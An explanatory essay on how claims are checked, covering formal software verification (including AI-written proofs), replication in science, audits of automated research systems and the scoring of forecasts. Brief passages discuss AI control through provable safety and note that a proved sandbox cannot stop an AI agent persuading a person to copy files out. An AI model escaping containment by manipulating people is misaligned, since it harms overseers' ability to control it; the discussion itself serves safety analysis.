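Another way to remove it is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it translates. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with such a proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) estimates that the proof is eight times as long as the compiler. Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. This is good evidence that the proof worked and that calling a whole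 program "verified" can mislead. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to drop the term "formally verified software" and say which properties of a program they have proved.

### Crash-free libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library.

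Claude proved that the compiled programs for 239 entry points exit normally on every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that this rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the conditions that programmers tell a program to check as it runs. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

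The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million total lines of proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

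The guarantee has other limits. It covers only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. They must be compiled for RISC-V processors and run with a fixed amount of memory under a simplified model of Linux. Most laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. An entry point may also leave parts of its library unused, and Claude couldn't find proofs for some targets.

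These proofs concern compiled code, so they don't depend on a compiler. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a type of processor common in laptops and servers. Keles agrees that working on compiled code reduces what users have to trust, but notes that they still have to trust large models of the processor and of Linux.

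A program can also do the wrong thing, such as putting a meeting on the wrong day, and still exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to specify the right answer. The project with Theorem did this in a few cases. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard.

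### Changing a program without losing its proof

The compression program lean-zip has a theorem about its output. For any data x and any compression setting s:

decompress(compress(x, s)) = x

Lorica describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster while Lean checked the proof after each change. If a change broke the proof, the agents had to repair it before anyone could accept the change. The resulting program compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program written in Rust, though other programs were faster and lean-zip used more memory.

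The theorem doesn't require any file to get smaller, so the agents needed separate performance measurements. It also doesn't show that other programs can read lean-zip's files, because its compressor and decompressor could both implement the file format incorrectly in the same way.

Most production software isn't written in Lean. Amazon's access-control language Cedar has a verified version in Lean and a separate Rust version that runs in production. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* quotes Cedar's developers explaining in 2024 that they had tested whether the two versions agreed but hadn't proved it. Running the Lean version in production would have made that proof unnecessary, but few programmers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries.

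### What De Millo, Lipton and Perlis got wrong

In a 1979 paper, De Millo and colleagues predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that a proof alone does little to convince mathematicians. Other mathematicians read it, simplify it, generalize it and use it in their own work, and confidence grows if it survives. For example, two groups of topologists had published contradictory results, and neither could find a mistake in the other's proof. Opinion shifted only when a third group obtained one of the results by another route. De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to read, so nobody would correct or reuse them.

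Several of their predictions failed:

- They believed it was impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real work. seL4 and CompCert are counterexamples.
- They called fully automated verification "out of the question". They imagined a programmer giving a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and concluded that it would never report success. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries are longer than anything they imagined, and Rocq accepted them.
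- They saw no reason to think that a proof could transfer to a program that differed by even one line. lean-zip's proof survived many rewrites, although the agents sometimes had to repair it.
- They thought no community could form around program proofs because nobody would have a reason to read someone else's. Keles notes that researchers have built other verified systems on top of seL4 and CompCert.

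These predictions failed largely because a sound checker can take the place of a reader. Someone who trusts the checker has a reason to believe an unreadable proof, whereas De Millo and colleagues thought people could only believe such a proof blindly. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would even prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

Other parts of the paper hold up better. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, thinks the paper was too pessimistic but right to doubt that methods for toy programs would simply scale up to real ones. The paper also points out that people's requirements are informal, so no proof can show that a formal specification captures them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing the specification and the model of the program.

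De Millo and colleagues also warned that checking a program against its specification shows little if the same people keep adjusting each to fit the other. This matters more when one AI model writes both, because models often leave requirements out of their specifications, as *SWE-Proof* found. Anthropic partly avoided the problem by taking its specifications from existing fuzz tests.

They estimated that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in a production system, and thought nobody could verify such code. Keles compares a user interface to a car seat, for which there are guidelines and customer demands but no formula. A proof can show that a button responds to every click, but not that people will understand what it does.

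The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. He wrote that it made excellent observations but treated the most naive supporters of verification as if they spoke for the whole field.

### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want proofs about what AI systems do outside the computer. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that such proofs are the only way to control AI systems far more capable than people. However intelligent a system is, it can't do what is provably impossible. An untrusted AI system could search for the proof, and a simple program could check it.

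*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes an approach with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that, according to the world model, the system will meet the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

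Consider a driverless shuttle that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at rate a. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v<sup>2</sup>/(2a)

Suppose the shuttle never exceeds 10 metres a second, reacts within half a second and slows by at least 5 metres a second every second. It then travels at most 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so it stops within 15 metres. A proof assistant could confirm this for every speed up to the limit. But on ice the shuttle might slow by only 1 metre a second every second and need 55 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, because it assumes stronger braking, but the shuttle could hit someone standing 20 metres away.

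James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish what an abstract program does, but only observation can show whether a physical machine behaves the same way. In 2014 researchers showed that reading one row of a memory chip rapidly and repeatedly could change data in neighbouring rows. On such a chip, a number could change even if the program had been proved never to alter it.

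Fetzer's argument also applies to Lean, because Lean runs on physical machines, but people can guard against a faulty computer by repeating the check on other computers. Repeating the check doesn't help with the shuttle, because every computer uses the same wrong assumption about the brakes.

Andrew Dickson (2024) applies the objection to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that the threats people fear most, such as an engineered virus, involve systems too complex to model precisely. Even with a good model, people would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions.

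Engineers can make cautious assumptions instead of precise ones. If the shuttle's designers assume icy roads and limit it to 5 metres a second, it stops within 2.5 + 12.5 = 15 metres even on ice. Sensors could also detect slipping wheels and lower the limit only when necessary. These measures slow the shuttle somewhat and add an assumption about the sensors, but they make the guarantee much more useful.

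Cautious assumptions are harder to find for biology or human behaviour. A model that treated every unfamiliar DNA sequence as dangerous would be safe, but it would rule out a lot of useful medicine. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for an engineered virus than for a shuttle's brakes.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI models finding proofs, and models have become much better at this since 2024. Researchers have also begun to prove properties of the software around AI systems. According to Fonseca, Theorem and Anthropic proved that a sandbox built on xv6, a small teaching operating system, isolates the programs inside it. Another company, SF-Tensor, is formalizing a low-level language for the graphics processors that run AI models.

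Formal verification has progressed mostly in systems whose rules were written by engineers. If the hardware works as described, a proof about a sandbox can show that an AI agent can't read files outside it, but the proof can't rule out the agent persuading someone to copy the files in.

### Encoding tax law

Statutes are written rules, so a programmer can turn some of them into code. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for this purpose. A lawyer and a programmer work together to place each piece of code beside the legal text it represents. Like many statutes, the language is built around general rules with exceptions.

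One example written in Catala is a section of US tax law about selling a home. Owners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from their taxable income if they owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. A married couple filing jointly can exclude up to $500,000 if they meet further conditions. The Catala version treats $250,000 as the general rule and $500,000 as an exception. On a profit of $600,000, the exception reduces the taxable amount from $350,000 to $100,000.

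If two exceptions apply at once and nobody has specified which takes priority, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. Such a conflict can reveal a gap in the law or in how the programmer encoded it. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the rules for French family benefits and found an error in the government's software. They also proved that a central step in Catala's compiler, the translation of exceptions into ordinary code, preserves the meaning of the rules.

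Tax offices and taxpayers can easily rerun such a program, and it gives the same answer for the same facts. But someone still has to supply and interpret those facts. Suppose the seller spent alternate weeks in two flats. US regulations list factors for deciding which was the principal residence, including where the owner works and which address appears on tax returns, but they don't assign weights to them. A programmer can leave the question as a yes-or-no input for an official to answer, or write a formula that settles a question the law leaves to judgment.

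Courts can also change which output of a program is right. A ruling has legal force because of the court's position, and a higher court can overturn it without finding new facts. If a court adopts a new reading of "principal residence", a program that followed the old reading gives the wrong answer from then on, even though nobody changed its code.

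## How well do experiments and replication check a scientific claim?

A proof that a shuttle stops in time depends on an assumption about its brakes, which only an experiment can test. But the experiment also depends on assumptions about instruments, materials and conditions, and its result can be misleading if any of them is false.

### What a surprising result refutes

In September 2011 physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. If correct, the result would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. But the physicists had assumed that they knew the distance, that the clocks at both ends agreed, and that the electronics added no unknown delay. A few months later they found a badly connected fibre-optic cable. New measurements showed no sign that neutrinos travel faster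 than light.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. A theory predicts a result only together with assumptions about the experiment. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further and argued that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

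Changing an assumption to save a theory is sometimes justified. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where they had calculated. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Duhem's problem is much less serious when scientists can test the new assumption separately from the theory, as astronomers could by looking for each planet with a telescope.

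### When only the result shows whether the experiment worked

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied a harder case. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium cylinders had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. Other physicists built similar detectors and saw nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were bad. A good detector would register the waves if there were any, so to find out which detectors were good, physicists had to know whether waves of that strength were reaching the Earth, which was the question they had built the detectors to answer. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

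Scientists usually check whether an instrument works by calibrating it with a known signal. Weber's method of analysis detected such test pulses less well than his critics' method did. He replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. Calibration does assume that the test signal resembles the real one, but Weber's reply left him with no independent evidence that his detector worked.

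Another solution is to compare results from instruments that are unlikely to have the same fault. In 2015 the two LIGO detectors, 3,000 kilometres apart in the United States, recorded the same gravitational wave within a hundredth of a second of each other. Two years later telescopes recorded light from a collision of stars that LIGO had just detected. A loose cable at one site could not explain either result.

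People can also agree on what counts as a good experiment before they see its result. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated experiments from influential papers, had experts review every plan in advance. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes one replication, which tested a drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The team could not get all the original cell lines, and the reviewers raised no concern when it proposed others from the same disease. After the replication found no significant effect, the reviewers suggested that the different cells explained the failure. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, though it matched the original study. They may have been right about the cells, but it would take another experiment to find out. The team published the reviewers' suggestions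 but refused to label the result "inconclusive".

### How much one positive result shows

Even a well-run experiment can give a wrong answer by chance. Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A study's *power* is the chance that it detects a real effect.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, in studies with 80% power. They detect 80 of the true effects. They also get positive results for 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are right, which is 64%. In general, if p is the share of hypotheses that are true, w is the power and e is the error rate, the share of positive results that are right is

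wp / (wp + e(1 − p))

If independent teams repeated all 125 studies with new data and the same power, they would confirm 64 of the 80 true findings and only about 2 of the 45 false ones, so about 97% of the findings that passed both times would be true. If the original studies had only 35% power, they would find 35 true effects along with the same 45 false ones, and about 44% of the positive results would be true before any replication.

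| Power of the original study | Power of the replication | Right after one positive result | Right after a successful replication | Right after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 97% | 27% |
| 35% | 80% | 44% | 93% | 14% |
| 35% | 35% | 44% | 84% | 35% |

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used this kind of reasoning to argue that most published research findings are false. The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of hypotheses are true, a share nobody can measure directly. If half were true, a single positive result from a study with 80% power would have a 94% chance of being right.

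The calculation also assumes that each team runs one test and reports it. A team that runs five independent tests of a false hypothesis has a 23% chance of at least one positive result. If every team ran five tests and reported only the positive results, about a third of those results would be right, even if no team missed a real effect.

In a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Errington and colleagues cite a comparison in which 56% of the main results in these reports were negative, compared with 4% in ordinary articles from the same journals. Authors may choose the format for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

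Studies also miss real effects, including 20 of the 100 in the first example. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare laboratory cancer research to a "diagnostic machine" for selecting which treatments go on to clinical trials. Repeating the positive results shows how many bad treatments the machine lets through, but not how many good ones it screens out.

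### Same data or new data

*Reproduction* means running the same analysis on the same data. Testing *robustness* means analysing the same data in other reasonable ways. *Replication* means asking the same question with new data. A program called SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, did all three for papers published in the social and behavioural sciences from 2009 to 2018. It ran from 2019 to 2026 and involved 865 researchers.

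Reproduction needs no new participants and should in principle always succeed. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that of 143 papers tested, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Missing material caused much of the difficulty, with data available for only 24% of 600 papers. When the original authors had shared both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely, but only 11% did when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census.

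For the robustness test, at least five analysts separately reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. About a third of the reanalyses found nearly the same effect size as the original, and 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. A reader of the original paper would have seen only one of these possible analyses.

According to the Center for Open Science, results on the three tests were only modestly correlated, so a claim that passes one may still fail another. Reanalyzing data won't remove an error made in collecting it, and the data behind a real effect may be missing, which makes reanalysis impossible.

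### Three large replication projects

The first of the large projects began in November 2011. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Despite the word "reproducibility" in the title, these were replications in the sense used here, because the teams collected new data. The cancer biology project and SCORE followed.

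| | Psychology | Cancer biology | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers repeated | 100 studies | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 274 claims from 164 papers |
| Significant again | 36% of studies | 43% of positive effects | 49% of papers |
| Size of effect | About half the original | Median 85% smaller | Median correlation of 0.10, down from 0.25 |
| Years | 2011–2015 | 2013–2020 | 2019–2026 |

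The percentages aren't comparable across fields, because the projects chose and counted their studies differently. The cancer figure comes from *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021). In that paper, Errington, Mathur and colleagues calculated that about 87% of the effects should have been significant again if the replications were consistent with the original experiments.

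The cancer project had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. No paper described an experiment fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking the authors for details. For 32% of the experiments, the authors gave no help or didn't reply. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment, and the average time from choosing a paper to publishing the replication was 197 weeks, nearly four years.

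Failing to check a result can cost more than checking it. Errington and colleagues describe an institute that retested over 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS that had appeared to work in mice, and none worked in the retests. Eight of them had already failed in clinical trials that involved thousands of patients and cost millions of dollars.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 definitions of successful replication to the SCORE replications and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most lenient definition pools the old and new data, so the original positive result counts towards its own confirmation. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that finds a much larger effect also counts as a failure. The 49% rate uses the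 most common definition, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

### What a failed replication shows

The 49% doesn't measure the share of claims that are true. The median original study in SCORE had a sample of 206, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study will get a positive result only if it happens to overestimate the correlation. Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, so they expected some effects to be smaller in the replications.

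Smaller effects are also harder to replicate. A replication with the median sample size of 545 would almost always detect a correlation of 0.25 but would miss one of 0.10 about 35% of the time. If false claims pass a replication by chance 2.5% of the time and true effects are as large as the original papers reported, a success rate of 49% implies that about 48% of the claims are true. If all the true effects are instead 0.10, the same success rate implies that about 75% of the claims are true, but the original papers greatly overstated the effects.

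A replication can also fail because the conditions have changed. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama in its materials. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, depending on which feature of Obama mattered. In about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance would have produced this in at most about 2.5% of papers if the original effects had been either real or absent, so some of the effects probably depend on circumstances that nobody had identified.

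Some replications end before they test the claim. One cancer replication required at least 80% of the tumour cells to carry an inserted gene. The team tried new cells and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped. It therefore didn't test the original finding that killing certain blood-vessel cells shrinks the tumour, although its difficulties are a reason to wonder how the original experiment worked.

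A failed replication should therefore lower confidence in a claim, by an amount that depends on the replication's power and how closely it matched the original. In the earlier example with 80% power, one failure reduced the chance that a finding was right from 64% to 27%. Further failures by independent teams would leave little reason to believe it.

A successful replication can support a false claim by repeating the original study's mistake. Coffee drinkers are more likely than other people to smoke, so a survey that ignored smoking would link coffee to lung cancer, and a second survey with the same design would find the link again. The 97% in the calculation accounts only for errors due to chance.

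### Can anyone check research by AI systems?

AI systems now carry out whole research projects, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Ding and colleagues, whose eight-tier ranking of checks appeared earlier, audited what developers had released for 24 automated research systems. The developers had released the code for 20 systems (83%), but random seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%). A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, and a trace is a log of what the system did. With the code alone, an outsider can run the system again but may get a different experiment and a different result.

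Developers of eight AI systems didn't disclose how they selected the results they reported. This matters more for AI than for human teams, because a system that can run 100 experiments overnight can easily find one that succeeds by chance.

Nine of the systems use their results to decide what to do next. Seven respond to an internal score or benchmark. An eighth works this way according to its developers, but their released material doesn't show how. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that predates today's AI agents, uses physical measurements to choose the next experiment.

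One person classified all the systems in the audit. A second person reclassified ten of them from the abstracts alone, and agreed with the first on 90% of the judgments about released material, 60% of those about how results were selected and 50% of those about how autonomous the systems were. The figures for code and seeds are therefore the most reliable. Nobody tested whether the released code runs, so outsiders may be able to reproduce the results of fewer than 38% of the systems.

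### Did A-Lab make new materials?

In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues presented A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software decides whether the synthesis worked by comparing the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target material. The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

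*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. Its main objection was that an X-ray pattern can fit more than one structure. Two metals in a crystal may occupy separate, regular positions, or they may share the same positions at random. If the metals have similar numbers of electrons, X-rays may not show the difference. A-Lab worked from predictions that included only the regular arrangements. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably random versions that chemists already knew.

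They also criticized the logic of the test. A-Lab's software checked whether the data matched the target material, but a good match is weak evidence if known compounds would match as well. To claim a new material, researchers have to show that known compounds don't explain the data.

In a post that Chemistry World quotes, Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built A-Lab, agreed that a person could analyse the samples better. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he provided more data to support the results.

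In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained that the materials had been new to the prediction platform but "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They withdrew one more material because it had been in the system's training data. Reviewers assessed the new analysis.

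The correction withdraws the claim that made the paper famous. It doesn't fully settle what A-Lab made, because the two groups drew different conclusions from the same kind of X-ray data. Analyzing those patterns further would help less than a different kind of measurement that can distinguish the regular arrangement from the random one.

### Checking claims against published papers

Most readers can't repeat an experiment, so they check a claim by reading the paper. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that AI has made plausible papers easy to write without making them much easier to check. A paper presents a network of claims, evidence and assumptions as continuous prose, so every reviewer has to reconstruct the network. AI models have the same difficulty, and Ma cites tests in which they found far too few of the serious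 errors in manuscripts to be useful as a filter. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper so that reviewers can check one link at a time.

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems judge a single claim. They took 718 short claims from expert-maintained databases, such as a claim that an object is a planet orbiting a particular star. On 406 of the biology claims, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that an expert had chosen. With five abstracts from a search engine, agreement fell to 52.2%. Always answering "true" would have scored 55%. When the model found no support for a claim, it tended to treat that as evidence against the claim.

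Agents that could keep searching did better. The table gives the share of claims on which each method agreed with the experts, and "don't know" counts as a disagreement.

| Subject of the claims | Five abstracts | Best of seven agents | Always answering "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between proteins | 66% | 86% | 38% |
| Molecules that bind to cell receptors | 48% | 78% | 60% |
| Proteins that control genes | 60% | 82% | 39% |
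| Planets around other stars | 36% | 70% | 54% |
| Long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei | 13% | 52% | 91% |

All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better. The last three sets are also unusually hard, because Ai and colleagues removed claims that a model could answer from memory. In the nuclear set, only eight of the 85 claims were false, so a method that accepted every claim would score 91%. The best agent on that set declined to answer 36% of the time.

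Even a perfect search would find only what scientists have published. For example, researchers reported an excited state of the nucleus niobium-86 with a half-life of about 56 seconds, but later work showed that the state doesn't exist. A checker that found only the first report would accept the claim. Experts correct their databases as later evidence appears, but the databases record the current consensus, which can also be wrong.

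The literature is also a biased sample of what researchers have found. Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the results reported in 200 of the SCORE papers were significant. A checker that counts supporting papers will therefore find support for many claims that would fail a replication, and several papers may repeat one original error. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review article, repeats the statement that A-Lab made 41 new compounds. Someone looking for a second source would find this review, but it adds no new evidence.

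## When and how can a forecast be checked?

Anyone who doubts an election forecast has to wait for its *resolution*, the later event or ruling that settles whether the forecast came true. Scientists who doubt a published result can repeat the experiment, but an election happens only once.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, another gives 60%, and the candidate loses. The first gave a loss a 30% chance and the second gave it 40%, so the result favours the second by only 4 to 3. A single outcome can be much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast. The same loss would favour someone who said 50% over someone who said 99% by 50 to 1.

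People therefore judge forecasters on many questions at once. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for every other probability. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either one without the other. Here are three forecasters in a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100:

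| | Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% every day | Perfect | None | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% on 40 days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on 60 days, of which 6 are wet | Perfect | Some | 0.15 |
| Cat | 60% on every wet day and 40% on every dry day | Poor | Perfect | 0.16 |

Ann's forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows the climate. Cat's are the most useful once people notice that it always rains when she says 60%.

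### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The last column of the table uses the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it. By then, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is now usually the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

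If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)q<sup>2</sup> = (q − p)<sup>2</sup> + p(1 − p)

Both sides multiply out to q<sup>2</sup> − 2pq + p. The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)<sup>2</sup> is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

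Without the squaring, forecasters could get a better expected score by exaggerating. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected difference between forecast and outcome is 0.42 for someone who says 70% and only 0.30 for someone who says 100%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, object to accuracy for a similar reason. It counts only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same.

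Calibration alone can rank forecasters wrongly. Suppose 100 cardinals are about to elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance will be perfectly calibrated on these 100 questions. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster knows more but looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the favourites wins instead of one in ten. The second forecaster still gets the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

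An average Brier score, where lower is better, can hide skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% on all the others averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others averages about 0.1, which is better. A government worried about pandemics might still prefer the first forecaster.

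### How many questions it takes

Suppose events in some category really happen 60% of the time. One forecaster always says 60% and another always says 70%. When an event happens, the 70% forecaster scores better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, the 60% forecaster scores better by 0.13 (0.36 against 0.49). On average the 60% forecaster leads by

0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01

The lead varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.098, so the standard error of its average over n questions is 0.098/√n. The expected lead equals two standard errors when √n is about 19.6, so n is about 380. Even then, the observed lead would fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. Raising the chance of a clear result to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions.

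In general, the number of questions needed is 16p(1 − p)/d<sup>2</sup>, where d is the error in the worse forecast. If the second forecaster said 90% instead of 70%, about 43 questions would be enough. If the error were only 5 percentage points, more than 1,500 questions would be needed.

About 96 questions are enough to show that 70% is too high, because the observed frequency only has to differ clearly from 70%. Showing that the 60% forecaster has the better score takes more questions, because the observed frequency then has to differ clearly from 65%, where the two forecasters' scores would tie.

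### What delays or spoils the check

If one suitable question resolved every week, 380 questions would take more than seven years. For distant events, people may have to rely on a forecaster's record on nearer ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The groups had disagreed about risks later in the century, and these results give little help in deciding which to believe.

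It is sometimes unclear whether a forecast event happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 95% chance of lasting until June, and soldiers exchange fire for an hour in May. Somebody has to rule on whether the ceasefire lasted. Paleka and colleagues note that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings, and that an AI search tool used to resolve questions got between 1% and 5% of them wrong. Such errors also weaken the incentive for forecasters to report their true confidence. If 2% of rulings are wrong, someone who is 99.9% sure of an event gets the best expected score by saying about 98%.

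The calculation of 380 also assumed that the questions were independent. After an American presidential election, dozens of questions about tariffs, student loans and immigration may turn out the same way because the same person won. If questions come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions give as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, 380 questions give as much information as about 69 independent ones.

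Forecasters can also gamble when questions are correlated. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that is a coin toss. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with 100% or 0% scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1. The gambler does worse on average but has an even chance of a perfect score, so a contest with enough gamblers will probably have one at the top. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

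A conditional forecast may never resolve. An engineer might warn that a river will flood a town within ten years unless the town raises the banks. If the town raises them, nobody can check the warning. The factual part of policy advice consists largely of such forecasts. People tend to avoid the options with the worst predicted results, so those predictions are the least likely to be tested.

Even when the condition occurs, the outcome may not show the condition's effect, which is what people care about. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election. The forecast could come true because a weak economy led voters to choose them, even if their victory did no harm. FRI researchers are therefore testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, where the researchers can reload a saved game, change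 one decision and see what difference it makes. They can check causal forecasts this way, but only forecasts about the game.

### How past events leak answers

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often ask AI models about events that have already happened, while trying to limit the models to information from before those events. This is called *backtesting*, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak to the models.

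A backtest only includes questions whose answers are already known, and that selection can reveal the answer. For example, in 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the question appears in a 2025 backtest, a model can infer that she didn't, because nobody could have known by then that she would. In one published dataset at least 3.8% of the questions had this kind of flaw, and in another at least 10% did.

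When researchers write forecasting questions from old news reports, the questions can also hint at their answers. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in advance, so the question itself suggests that it happened.

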